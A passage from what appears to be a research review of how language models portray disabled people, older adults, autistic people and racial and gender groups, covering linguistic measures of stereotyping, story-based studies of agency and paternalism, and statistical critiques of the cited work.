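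Beukeboom (2025) updates this work in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* and identifies generalisation as the central mechanism. A writer can generalise across people, situations or time. The generic sentence "Blind lawyers are determined" generalises across people. "Dana is determined" is about one person but generalises across situations, and "Dana asked for a second hearing" generalises across neither.

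Describing someone with a noun can also make a trait seem more permanent. In one experiment that Beukeboom and Burgers describe, children aged five and seven heard about a girl called Rose who ate a lot of carrots. They thought her habit was more lasting when told "She is a carrot eater" than when told "She eats carrots whenever she can". Nouns also tend to be all-or-nothing, since someone can be slightly athletic but is either an athlete or not.

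Speakers often add a modifier when a person doesn't fit their expectations, as in "female surgeon". Treating the woman as a special type of surgeon lets them keep their general idea of surgeons. "Blind lawyer" could have the same effect, although a writer may have a good reason to mention the blindness.

The framework ranks verbs and adjectives by how abstract they are. An action verb ("she kicks him") is the most concrete, a verb for a state ("she hates him") is more abstract, and an adjective ("she is aggressive") is the most abstract. People tend to describe expected behaviour more abstractly, which suggests one way to read the invented profile of Dana as a blind lawyer. The profile describes her in abstract terms, as "inspiring" and courageous, as if these were normal traits of a blind person, and uses "despite" and "never" to present her ordinary career as an exception. It is not yet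 known whether real models combine abstract praise with such markers of exception in this way.

Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024), in *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, tested how models process generic sentences. They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of a stereotype and measured how predictable its last part became. For this they used surprisal, which is high when the model considers a word unlikely:

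surprisal = −log P(word | preceding words)

One test measured whether words such as "all", "most" or "some" best fit stereotypes about real groups and an invented people, the Craguils. "All" fits better than "some" if "murderers" is more probable (has a lower surprisal) after "all craguils are" than after "some craguils are". With Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, "all" was most often the best fit for negative stereotypes and "most" for positive ones.

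The researchers also changed the label, for example from "Catalans" to "people who are Catalan". With the longer wording, "some" became the word that most often fit best in negative stereotypes about real groups. That supports one argument for person-first language, that it weakens generalisations. But for invented groups, "all" still fit best most often. The experiment measured how well given words fit, so it doesn't show which sentences the model would write itself.

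Generic sentences are rare in ordinary text. *GeniL* (Davani, Gubbi Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) collected more than 50,000 sentences from the web in nine languages, each naming a group and a trait associated with it. On average, only 5.9% expressed or mentioned a generalisation. "My French friends think I am rude", for example, contains "French" and "rude" but makes no claim about French people. A program that searched for generics would probably find fewer still in profiles of individuals, even if every profile of a blind person called that person inspiring.

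### Scoring the grammar automatically

Görge and colleagues turned the framework into a score for single sentences. Their program asks a language model to find the words that refer to a group or one of its members, and then to answer questions about the grammar. Does the label refer to the whole group or to an individual? Is it a noun? Is the description abstract or concrete? The program then combines the answers with weights:

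score = β₀ + β₁*A*₁ + … + βₙ*A*ₙ

Each *A* is 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it isn't. Görge and colleagues chose the weights (β) that best reproduced existing human rankings of how strongly sentences express stereotypes. The most influential feature was whether the label refers to a whole group, followed by the label's connotation and then how abstract the description is.

Two people first annotated 100 sentences about race or gender and agreed on the correct answers. The next table shows how often three of the five tested models gave the same answer, in percent.

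| Feature | GPT-4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific or generic person | 92 | 87 | 78 |
| Noun or another form | 88 | 90 | 78 |
| Signal words such as "always" | 84 | 73 | 59 |
| Explanation of the behaviour | 74 | 78 | 62 |
| Abstract or concrete description | 67 | 71 | 53 |

The models identified nouns well but often misjudged abstraction, apparently because they had trouble focusing on the verbs and adjectives alone. They all date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

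The score's main problem for texts about disability is that it omits the constructions most typical of inspiring profiles, and better models wouldn't solve this. Görge and colleagues excluded negation and irony from the start to keep the judgements objective. They later dropped signal words, such as "unexpectedly", which mark a person as an exception, because these received an implausible weight. Their sample contained very few of these words, and none of the five models identified any of them correctly. "Dana Reyes has never let blindness define her" would therefore get no points for its negation, and it would also score lower because it concerns one person.

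The score also doesn't depend on what the sentence claims. "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "Women don't know how to drive" both score 0.63, but their human scores are 0.49 and 0.68. Across 26 example sentences from the paper, the grammatical score differs from the human one by 0.07 on average. Giving every sentence the average human score would produce an error of 0.08. The examples may include unusually difficult cases, but they suggest that grammar alone explains little of what people perceive as a stereotype.

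### How to test length and syntax

A good test would give the model the same facts about every person. For example, it could ask for a profile of Dana Reyes, a lawyer who won a contract dispute in March, and describe her as blind, as left-handed, or with neither detail. The left-handed version shows how much adding any detail changes the text. A researcher studying length should not specify a word count. For sentence structure, it is better to request a fixed number of words, because a longer text gives the model more room for complicated sentences.

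The two invented texts about Dana at the beginning illustrate some possible measures.

| Measure | A lawyer | A blind lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 12.5 | 21.5 |
| T-units per sentence | 1 | 1 |
| Words before the main subject, per sentence | 1.5 | 9 |

*Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures* (2024) compares human and model-written exam essays in Portuguese by words per sentence and T-units per sentence. A T-unit is a main clause plus any subordinate clauses attached to it. In the example, the sentences about the blind lawyer are longer, though both texts have one T-unit per sentence. Much of the extra length comes from phrases before the subject, such as "Despite losing her sight as a child".

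Another common measure is dependency distance, which is how many words separate a word's position from that of the word it depends on grammatically. The subject is right next to its verb in "Dana Reyes won" but four words away in "Dana Reyes, who is blind, won". Just mentioning a disability can therefore make a text look more complex. The control condition corrects for this because "who is left-handed" has the same effect.

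Readability formulas need more caution, because they react to long words as well as long sentences. One widely used formula, Flesch–Kincaid, estimates the required school grade as follows:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

A readability formula gives "Dana is a blind lawyer" a grade of about 3 and "Dana is a visually impaired lawyer" about 10, although both sentences have the same structure. The effect is smaller in longer texts, but researchers should still replace the words for each identity with a common placeholder before using such a formula. Measures of abstraction can also pick up differences in topic. Guilbeault and Desikan (2026) found in *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* that words for things that are hard to picture tend to have more masculine associations.

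Lexical diversity depends on length too. The simplest measure divides the number of different words by the total number of words, and it falls as a text gets longer and words recur. In Bombieri and colleagues' study, the average difference in post length across the three models was roughly 33%. If the number of different words grows in proportion to *n*^0.7, where *n* is the length of the text, a post that is 33% longer would appear about 8% less diverse even if the model used words in the same way. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the ratio for every stretch of 50 consecutive words and averaging the results.

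Finally, the researcher has to decide how many prompts to write and how often to repeat them. Let *k* be the number of matched pairs and *n* the number of answers to each prompt. Let τ be the standard deviation of the identity's effect from one pair to another, and σ the standard deviation of answers to the same prompt. The variance of the estimated average difference is:

τ²/*k* + 2σ²/(*kn*)

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the second term. If τ and σ are both 20 words, six pairs with 60 answers per prompt produce 720 texts and a standard error of 8.3 words. Thirty pairs with one answer per prompt produce only 60 texts but a lower standard error of 6.3 words. Thirty pairs with 12 answers per prompt also produce 720 texts, and the standard error falls to 3.9 words.

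## Who acts, decides and needs help in generated stories?

"Dana helped Sam find the courtroom" and "Sam helped Dana find the courtroom" differ in who knows the way and who needs help. Word counts can't detect this difference because both sentences have the same words and structure. A model makes many such choices when it writes a story. Someone who asks for a story about saving money names only a topic, so the model has to decide who the main character is, what goes wrong, who fixes it and who gets the praise.

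Agency is the degree to which a text shows a person acting, deciding and leading instead of receiving help or having things done to them. A character can need help without losing agency. A blind lawyer who asks a clerk to read out a handwritten note and then decides to object to it is still in charge of her case. If the clerk decides the hearing would be too stressful for her and sends her home, that is paternalism, which means making decisions for other adults, supposedly for their own good.

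Stories have also become more useful for testing bias because recent models do well on older bias tests. According to Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), most well-known tests have a model recognise a stereotype or complete a template sentence, and these no longer reveal much about recent models. They instead analysed more than 650,000 stories by 23 models in ten languages. Each harmful stereotype they found was usually specific to one language or cultural region.

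In *I wouldn't say offensive but*, Gadiraju, Kane and colleagues (2023) had 56 disabled people try out a chatbot with requests such as a story about a person with disabilities doing their job or going on an adventure. The researchers chose these prompts to get detailed answers without trying to provoke offensive ones. Participants recognised the "able-bodied savior", a non-disabled character who rescues the disabled one. The study had no matching stories about non-disabled people, so it can't show how often the chatbot wrote rescues for non-disabled characters.

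### People with intellectual disabilities

*Identifying Implicit Bias in LLM-based Chat AI Toward People with Intellectual Disabilities* (Coffey, Krahn and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on a large scale. An intellectual disability affects learning, reasoning and everyday skills from childhood. Five models wrote roughly 25,000 short stories, half about people with intellectual disabilities and half about people with no stated diagnosis. The characters crossed streets, played sports, went to shops and worked, according to Disability Scoop's *AI Has Ideas About Intellectual Disabilities. It's Not Always Accurate*. GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, then coded the stories, including those it had written.

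Special Olympics, the sports organisation that sponsored the study, summarised the results in a press release, *Is AI Fair?* (2026). All five models more often portrayed people with intellectual disabilities as childlike, dependent and under supervision. The characters tended to seem younger, even when the prompt gave no age. The stories also presented them as inspiring for doing everyday things, contained more hesitation about including them, and sometimes had a negative tone.

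The only effect size in the press release is that stories about people with intellectual disabilities were, in some cases, "over 100 times" more likely to have a paternalistic tone. The release gives no figures for supervision, apparent age, inspiration or reluctance to include the person.

The figure of 100 could mean that paternalism is occasional in the models' stories about people with intellectual disabilities, or that it is the norm. If every model wrote the same number of stories, each wrote about 2,500 per group. One paternalistic story in the control group and 101 in the other would produce a ratio of 101, although only 4% of the stories about people with intellectual disabilities would be paternalistic. If the figure is an odds ratio, it could instead mean that 84% of the stories about this group were paternalistic, compared with 5% in the control group.

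GPT-4-Turbo's coding could also have exaggerated the difference, because most stories presumably showed whether the character had a disability. The model might have coded "her brother walked beside her" as supervision if the character was disabled and as company if she wasn't.

Special Olympics objects to the inspirational portrayals because people with intellectual disabilities already do these everyday tasks, an argument close to Stella Young's. But the organisation doesn't always avoid this style itself. Its website introduces an article about Nyasha Derera, a Zimbabwean athlete who ran the Berlin Marathon, with the claim that he "has been beating the odds for his entire life". Running a marathon deserves praise, but "beating the odds" presupposes that nobody expected much of him.

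The reluctance to include people is the most unusual of these findings, since most of the earlier evidence about disability concerned excessive praise. But the same plot could easily contain both reluctance and inspiration. For example, a football team might doubt that a new player with an intellectual disability can keep up, let her join anyway and learn a lesson about acceptance. The player would be praised, but her teammates would make the decisions and learn the lesson.

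### Older adults

Psychologists distinguish hostile ageism, which includes resentment and exclusion, from benevolent ageism, which treats older people warmly but assumes that they are less capable and need protection. Sojib, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change*, looked for both in 594 stories by GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1. Each prompt asked for a 500-word story about one of 22 topics, such as online banking or making friends, "for an older adult", "for a younger adult" or "for a person". Each model answered every prompt three times, and Claude Opus 5.5 coded the main character's age, who solved the central problem and who helped.

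When the prompt said only "a person", the median protagonist was 30 years old. The median was 23 when the prompt asked for a younger adult and 72 when it asked for an older adult. Only 24% of the "a person" stories stated an age, so the coder estimated the rest from details such as the character's career. The median was also 30 among the stories that did state an age. Only 6% of the protagonists in the "a person" stories were between 40 and 59, and all 15 who were 60 or older came from Gemini's stories.

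Sojib and colleagues also calculated where the unspecified protagonists stood between the two labelled groups, using the median ages for each topic and model:

position = (unspecified − younger) / (older − younger)

On a scale where 0 matches the younger protagonists and 1 matches the older ones, the average was 0.23. Young adults are the unmarked, or default, people in these stories, and 50-year-olds rarely appear unless the user asks for one.

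The next table compares the stories for younger and older adults, in percent. The figures for help leave out stories in which the helper's age was unclear.

| Model | Protagonist | Help from another generation | Help from a peer | Protagonist solves the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | younger | 25 | 31 | 58 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | older | 41 | 8 | 58 |
| GPT-5 | younger | 48 | 32 | 48 |
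| GPT-5 | older | 76 | 0 | 47 |
| Llama 3.1 | younger | 19 | 26 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 | older | 50 | 17 | 33 |

Across all three models, older protagonists received help in roughly 63% of stories and younger ones in roughly 60%. In the stories by Gemini and GPT-5, older protagonists received help slightly less often than younger ones. Leaving out help from peers makes older people look more dependent, because younger characters helped in about 55% of the stories about older adults, while older characters helped in 30% of those about younger adults.

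The larger difference is in who helps. GPT-5 never had a peer help an older protagonist. We should expect some shift towards younger helpers, since a 72-year-old has fewer older people to ask, but that doesn't explain the complete absence of peers. It may be partly because the models gave older characters few friends. Sojib and colleagues found that stories about older people's social lives often began with loss. In one by Llama, a woman's husband has died, her children have left home, and her friends have died or moved away. Younger characters could be lonely too, but usually because they had moved or were shy.

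Older protagonists solved the central problem in 46% of their stories, and younger ones in 57%. This gap wasn't significant in the analysis by Sojib and colleagues, who grouped the three answers to each prompt because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If all 396 stories were independent, the gap would be narrowly significant, with a z-score of about 2.2. The table shows that it came entirely from Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024. The other two models are from 2025, so newer models may have improved, although differences between the companies could also explain the result.

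When the prompt didn't give the protagonist's age, the protagonist solved the problem even more often, in 68% of stories. Perhaps any mention of age makes a model more likely to add a helper. The wording of the prompts may also matter, because "for a younger adult" could describe the story's intended reader, and a story written for younger adults might well include a mentor with good advice.

### Margaret's eagerness and other compliments

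The title of Sojib and colleagues' paper comes from a story Llama generated about career growth, in which Margaret is eager to make a change "despite her age". Margaret is the subject of the sentence, she wants something, and the tone is cheerful. A program that checked only for active characters and positive wording would not flag the sentence.

"Despite her age" implies that age normally makes people less eager. That assumption is harder to defend than the one in "Despite being blind, Dana Reyes won the case", because an inaccessible courtroom could make it harder for a blind lawyer to win. Eagerness is an attitude, so the sentence about Margaret suggests that older people themselves lose interest in new things. "Although the firm rarely promoted anyone over 50, Margaret applied" would attribute the difficulty to the firm. The model could also have left out "despite her age", since Margaret's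 plans make sense without it.

A story about career growth needs an obstacle, and the prompt specified only Margaret's age, but other stories show that a model can find a better obstacle than age. GPT-5 wrote about Mariela, who has years of experience with drivers, storms and shortages but lacks the certificates for work she already knows how to do. In a story by Gemini, an automated logistics system fails and an older worker called Arthur proposes a solution based on his practical knowledge. Gemini gave the name Arthur to 64 of its 66 older protagonists.

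The help in the stories also differs in whether it gives people more control over their lives. In one story by GPT-5, a grandson gives his grandmother more control by enlarging the text in her transport app and teaching her the touchscreen gestures, after which she can presumably plan her own journeys. In two stories by Gemini, the help takes control away. A daughter in one decides to renovate her father's home and tells him, "It's for your safety, Dad." In the other, a smart refrigerator locks a drawer for its owner's protection.

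Still, a story can portray paternalism in order to criticise it. In a GPT-5 story about automated systems, a character feels like "a guest in her own life", which sounds more like a complaint about the technology than a recommendation. A coder would need to record whether the protagonist objects and who gets their way in the end. Sojib and colleagues give examples of other people making decisions for the protagonist, but don't report how many stories include this. Their coder also rated each protagonist's warmth and competence from 1 to 7. Analysing these ratings would have directly tested for benevolent ageism, but the paper doesn't do so.

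### Autistic students in a simulation

Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, had a model act out a situation instead of narrating it. In their software, a language model plays several characters, called agents, each with its own personality, memories and daily plans. The agents move around a virtual town and can start a conversation when they come close to each other. GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, played four students in the same dormitory. The students had four hours to agree on the topic and format of a group assignment and complete it.

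One student was autistic in each simulation, and the others knew this. The researchers ran 30 simulations with each student as the autistic one, 120 in total, so the results don't depend on one character's gender, subject or personality. After each conversation, they interviewed both agents, using GPT-4o-mini to generate the answers. The table shows how often agents said yes to two questions about their partner.

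| Question | Non-autistic agent about an autistic partner | Autistic agent about a non-autistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Did you treat your partner differently because they are (or aren't) autistic? | 77% | 39% |
| Did you have difficulties because your partner is (or isn't) autistic? | 35% | 76% |

In the model's output, non-autistic students did most of the adapting and autistic students had most of the difficulties. Yet the autistic students gave an average rating of 9.2 out of 10 for how well the others treated them, and only 2.2 for how differently the others treated them. Apparently they either didn't notice the special treatment or didn't see it as special.

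The explanations were friendly. Non-autistic students showed "kindness and patience", checked on their autistic partner's progress and offered help. One answer called a supportive approach "often necessary" with someone on the autism spectrum. In another, an autistic student's group seemed to treat her "as an equal member", a phrase that suggests equal treatment is not the norm.

Park and colleagues contrast these answers with the "double empathy problem", an autistic researcher's theory that communication between autistic and non-autistic people breaks down because both sides have trouble understanding each other. GPT-4o-mini instead tended to treat autistic students' communication as the problem and made the non-autistic students responsible for solving it.

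The questions probably encouraged some of this. Asking a model whether it treated someone differently because of their autism may make it more likely to say yes, and pairs of non-autistic students didn't get an equivalent question. Only the question about whether non-autistic agents had any difficulties with their partner has a proper control. They reported difficulties after 58% of conversations with autistic partners and 43% of those with other non-autistic students. The paper reports this gap as statistically significant, but the test treats 1,336 answers as independent even though they came from only 120 simulations.

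The researchers also analysed what the agents said about the conversations, but did not check these answers against how the agents behaved. Many of the quoted answers describe things that could happen. For example, Alex "might struggle to concentrate" if the room is loud, and Wolfgang's attention to detail "might lead to a slower pace". These are general expectations about autistic people and may have had nothing to do with what happened in the conversations. Comparing the answers with the conversations would show whether Wolfgang slowed the group down or organised most of the project.

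### Warmth without much control

People with intellectual disabilities, older adults and autistic students all receive much kindness in these texts, often from someone better able to manage the situation. Psychologists have long observed a similar pattern in human stereotypes, which their stereotype content model classifies by warmth and competence. Older people are stereotyped as warm but not very competent, and this combination invites pity and paternalism more than contempt.

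Each group loses agency in a different way. Other people supervise characters with intellectual disabilities, make decisions for them and hesitate to include them. Older protagonists in stories by GPT-5 and Gemini solve their problems as often as younger ones, but they rely on younger helpers, and some stories present their ambitions as surprising. The autistic students remain full members of the group, but their participation seems to depend on other people's patience.

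The portrayals also differ in warmth. Coffey and colleagues found some negativity towards people with intellectual disabilities, whereas the autistic students mostly expressed gratitude. The three studies used different models, tasks and measures, so they can't show which group loses the most agency. The newest model named as a source of stories is Gemini 3 Flash, from December 2025, so it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 write the same way.

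### When is the help realistic?

Some people need support, and a model that made every character self-sufficient would misrepresent them. This argument is especially strong for intellectual disability, which by definition involves difficulty with everyday skills. In a response to the study published by Special Olympics, the Hawaiian athlete Renee Manfredi accepts that she may need extra support but adds that she is "also more than that". The organisation points out that many people with intellectual disabilities live independently and make their own decisions.

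One way to test for realism is to compare stories with population data. *Extracting intersectional stereotypes from embeddings* made a similar comparison for stereotypes about race, gender and social class in English text, and found that they aligned with American data. But a generalisation can be accurate on average and still be a stereotype when a writer applies it to every individual. Population data also reflects discrimination. If few people with intellectual disabilities have jobs, one reason may be that employers don't hire them, and a realistic story could be about an employer who refuses to.

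The control stories may be unrealistic too. Bombieri and colleagues noticed that posts for generic personas were often unrealistic. In Sojib and colleagues' study, protagonists of unspecified age solved the central problem in 68% of stories, but we don't know how often real people solve such problems without relying on someone else. If models make characters with no specified group too independent, part of the gap between groups comes from the control stories rather than from how models portray disabled or older people.

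A better test would specify the need for support in the prompt. For example, a researcher could ask for stories about Leo, aged 35, who needs help reading a bus timetable. In half of the prompts he has an intellectual disability, and in the other half he has just moved to the country and doesn't know the language. Stating his age matters because models tend to make people with intellectual disabilities seem younger, and supervision at a bus stop would be appropriate for a small child. The researcher could also add to some prompts that Leo travels alone every day, and leave his travel habits out of others.

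The table gives invented results for the percentage of stories in which someone else decides where Leo goes.

| What the prompt says | Intellectual disability | No disability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about travel | 60 | 3 |
| Needs help with the timetable | 40 | 15 |
| Travels alone every day | 20 | 2 |

When the prompt gives no information about travel, the gap is 57 percentage points, which could reflect real differences in support needs. When both versions of Leo need the same help, the gap is still 25 points. This figure alone wouldn't prove stereotyping, because Leo might have other needs that the prompt doesn't mention. The last row is harder to explain by support needs, because Leo travels alone every day, yet someone else still chooses his destination in a fifth of the stories about him as a disabled man.

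The coders should record separately whether Leo needs help, whether he asks for it, who makes the decisions and whether he helps anyone else. A story in which he asks the driver about the timetable and then gives directions to a tourist would count as showing both support and high agency. Readers with intellectual disabilities should also judge some of the stories, much as disabled readers rated individual sentences in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*.

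Finally, researchers have to assess the stories both individually and as a set. Suppose 40% of adults with intellectual disabilities shop with a companion. One story about an accompanied trip would be realistic, but a model that included a companion in every shopping story would leave out the 60% who shop alone.

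## How are race, gender and other identities written about?

Many of the methods for studying texts about disabled people come from earlier research on race and gender. That research found some of the same patterns, such as constant praise for resilience, and others that seem specific to race or gender, such as a fascination with exotic looks.

### Mostly compliments

Cheng and colleagues collected 2,700 descriptions of people, which they call personas, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in late 2022 and early 2023. Each prompt named one of five ethnic groups and one of three genders, as in "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." A classifier could tell the groups apart by the words in their descriptions.

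In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to five open models from 2024 and early 2025, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3. They asked the models to write self-descriptions and social media bios as members of the same 15 groups. The table shows some of the most distinctive words from both studies.

| Group | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Five open models |
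|---|---|---|
| Black women | strength, resilience, beautiful, braids, crown | strength, resilience, sister, justice, ancestors |
| Asian women | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, silky, golden | petite, almond-shaped, delicate, golden, heritage |
| Latina women | vibrant, beautiful, curves, rhythm, indigenous | vibrant, proud, warm, heritage, mujer |
| Middle Eastern women | hijab, modest, headscarf, colorful, intricate | faith, heritage, traditions, warmth, independent |
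| Nonbinary people | gender, identity, norms, expectations, androgynous | gender, identity, binary, pronouns, heritage |

None of these words is an insult. The personas' average VADER scores were 0.93 for GPT-3.5 and 0.83 for GPT-4, where 1 is the most positive score possible. Many of the words describe appearance, as you'd expect when the prompt asks people to describe themselves, but the words for white people were plain ones such as "blue", "fair" and "freckles". Cheng and colleagues argue that "petite" and "curvy" only have meaning relative to a white norm, and that the words for Asian women match a Western image of them as exotic and submissive. "Vibrant", "rhythm" and "curves" fit an equally old image of Latina women.

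The models wrote about nonbinary personas almost entirely in terms of their identity, discussing gender, norms and expectations where a real person might have mentioned a job or a hobby. They often gave Middle Eastern personas a religion that the prompt hadn't mentioned. The researchers also collected 30 short stories per group and found the same pattern. Apart from words naming the group, the only words typical of unmarked characters were neutral, such as "town" and "shop". Stories about Asian people featured martial arts, and in stories about women of colour, the models often described the heroine as determined and hard-working.

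Cheng and colleagues also compared the models' personas with human texts from an earlier study, in which Black and white Americans described themselves, both as they were and as if they were of the other race. The models used more words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white people than these participants did, but only flattering or neutral ones, such as "tall" and "athletic". The models never used words such as "lazy", "criminal" and "uneducated", while the participants used a wider range of the listed words. This comparison is weaker evidence than the word lists above, because it covers only two groups and "tall" may simply describe a tall person.

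The newer study found the same pattern in later models from several developers. "Resilience" was still a distinctive word for Black personas, and "heritage" was among the top words for eight of the nine Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern groups. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas had the most distinctive words. Two of the larger models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worst, and the smallest model tested, OLMo 2 7B, did best.

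Lutz and colleagues also found that models prompted in English sometimes answered in another language, almost always when they were playing a Hispanic person. Nobody seems to have reported this before. The rate depended heavily on the model and the wording. OLMo 2 32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English when given prompts of the type "Think of a Hispanic woman", but none when the prompts used surnames instead of labels. Someone who asks a question in English can normally expect an answer in English, even though many Hispanic Americans speak Spanish. The researchers connect the switch in language to the stereotype of the perpetual foreigner, which treats members of an ethnic minority as outsiders however long their families have lived in the country.

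### Letters and biographies

Psychologists distinguish between agentic and communal praise. Agentic language presents someone as assertive, influential and ready to take the initiative, as in "Dana Reyes led the negotiations." Communal language presents them as caring, helpful and good at maintaining relationships, as in "Dana Reyes is a warm colleague who always finds time to help." Research on reference letters written by people has found that readers tend to consider candidates described in agentic language more hireable.

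The distinction only partly matches agency in the sense of who acts and decides in a story. A lawyer who helps a colleague is acting, and may have decided to do so herself, so a text can be highly communal without making anyone look helpless.

Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, ran two tests of ChatGPT's reference letters. The first used 120 letters written from little more than the candidate's name, gender, age and occupation. The odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high in letters for men as in letters for women, and the odds of a communal word 0.91 times as high. The odds hardly differed for words about leadership (1.07) or professional life (1.00). With so few letters, most of these differences could be due to chance.

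The larger test used biographies from Wikipedia, each in a male and a female version. ChatGPT turned them into 6,028 letters, and Alpaca, a small open model, into 4,228. A classifier then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal. Letters for men were significantly more agentic, with a *t*-value of 10.5 for ChatGPT and 8.4 for Alpaca. But *t*, like a z-score, grows with the amount of data. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of letters for men and women, the size of the difference in standard deviations is:

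*d* = *t* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

Assuming half the letters were for men and half for women, *d* is about 0.27 for ChatGPT and 0.26 for Alpaca. A randomly chosen letter for a man would then be more agentic than one for a woman about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. The difference is hard to notice in a single letter but could matter across thousands.

The researchers' hand-picked examples are more striking. Given the same biography, ChatGPT described a female candidate as "great to work with" and a male one as "a standout in the industry". The lists of distinctive words show a less clear pattern. ChatGPT's ten most typical adjectives for men include "kind", "generous" and "humble", and its nouns for women include "trailblazer" and "icon".

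Wan and colleagues also found that in letters for women, sentences the biography didn't support were less agentic than the letter as a whole. They interpret this as the model amplifying its bias when it invents things. For men, they tested whether invented sentences were more agentic than the whole letter, and got a p-value of 1.00. In a one-sided test, a value that high means the difference went strongly the other way, so invented sentences were less agentic for men too. This suggests a simpler explanation, perhaps that models tend to pad letters with remarks about how pleasant someone is.

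### A benchmark for race and gender together

*White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) extended this work to race. Its benchmark has 5,400 prompts for biographies, reference letters and reviews of professors, each stating the person's name, race and gender. Wan and Chang tested GPT-3.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are all small or old by current standards.

They also built a better classifier of agentic and communal language. GPT-3.5 rewrote sentences from Wikipedia biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and human annotators checked the results. A BERT model trained on these sentences classified 92% of the test sentences correctly, compared with 66% for the classifier from the earlier study of letters and 47% for counting words from fixed lists. Classification errors usually hide a difference between men and women rather than create one, unless the classifier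 makes different mistakes for each group.

Wan and Chang report the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. Because the classifier puts every sentence in one category or the other, this doubles the apparent size of any difference between groups. The table instead gives the percentage of agentic sentences in reference letters.

| Person described | GPT-3.5 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
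|---|---|---|---|
| White man | 59.9 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Hispanic man | 57.6 | 54.4 | 60.5 |
| Asian man | 57.4 | 54.0 | 60.8 |
| Black man | 56.7 | 49.6 | 56.5 |
| White woman | 55.1 | 48.5 | 58.3 |
| Asian woman | 52.6 | 48.5 | 57.0 |
| Hispanic woman | 53.0 | 46.3 | 53.8 |
| Black woman | 52.3 | 47.4 | 52.7 |

The gender difference is small but consistent. Texts about men were more agentic than texts about women of the same race in all 36 comparisons, which covered three models, three kinds of text and four racial groups. In GPT-3.5's biographies, the average difference was about four percentage points, or less than one sentence in a 20-sentence text.

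The results for race are more mixed than the paper's title suggests. Black women had the lowest share of agentic sentences in five of the nine combinations of model and text type, and Hispanic women in the other four. White men had the highest share in five, Asian men in three and Hispanic men in one. In biographies by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Asian people had a higher average share than white people. That doesn't rule out stereotypes about Asian people. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) had 19 models rate texts containing different names. With Asian names, 17 models rated people as more intelligent, but 18 rated them as less confident and less sociable.

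Wan and Chang conclude that models are more gender-biased than human writers, but their data support this only for reviews of professors. In human-written biographies, the gender difference was about five percentage points, slightly more than for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 and slightly less than for Mistral. They had no human-written letters, so they used model-written letters from the earlier study instead. Those letters were based on detailed biographies and showed only about half the gender difference of GPT-3.5's letters in the benchmark. This suggests that models rely less on gender when given more information about the person.

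Newer evidence on letters is mixed. Mao and colleagues' letters from ChatGPT-5.0 showed about as many significant differences between men and women as chance would produce. But with 30 letters per group, the standard error of *d* is about 0.26, so a difference as small as the one in the letters from 2023 would usually not have been significant. The result therefore rules out only a large bias in that model.

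### Are some groups more alike than others?

Models can also describe a group in ways that are harmless in each text but repetitive across many. *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) treats homogeneity bias, the tendency to describe members of one group as more alike than members of another, as a separate form of bias in generated text. One story about a blind lawyer with a guide dog is plausible, but if the next 50 blind lawyers also have guide dogs and supportive colleagues, the model seems to be reusing one character.

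To measure similarity, researchers convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For two embeddings *u* and *v*, the usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers calculate it for every pair of texts about a group (4,950 pairs for 100 texts) and take the average.

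Naming an identity can by itself raise this average similarity. Suppose each embedding has a part that all the texts share and a part of its own, and the individual parts are unrelated. The average similarity then equals the shared part's portion of the squared length. If that portion is 30% for stories about lawyers, their average similarity is 0.30. Stories about blind lawyers also share the subject of blindness, which might raise the figure to 0.40 even if the lawyers' careers and personalities vary just as much. Researchers can reduce this problem by deleting the identity words, or by comparing the stories with others that share a different trait, such as stories about left-handed lawyers.

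Lutz and colleagues removed the identity words that came from the prompt before measuring similarity. Nonbinary personas were still the least varied, and male personas were among the most varied. Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied than the other ethnic groups. Related words such as "heritage" and "pronouns" remained in the texts, so a focus on identity may still explain part of the difference. That focus is also part of the problem, since the models could have written about something else.

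Lee and Jeon (2025) also found that models write more predictably about minority identities, according to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a review of research on output diversity. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) cites work showing that homogeneity bias persists when researchers adjust the settings that control how a model chooses its words.

To judge how varied the texts should be, researchers also need to know how much real members of each group differ. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson asked people and four models from 2023, including GPT-4, the same open questions. They collected 100 answers per group from each source. One question was what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, and others were about politics.

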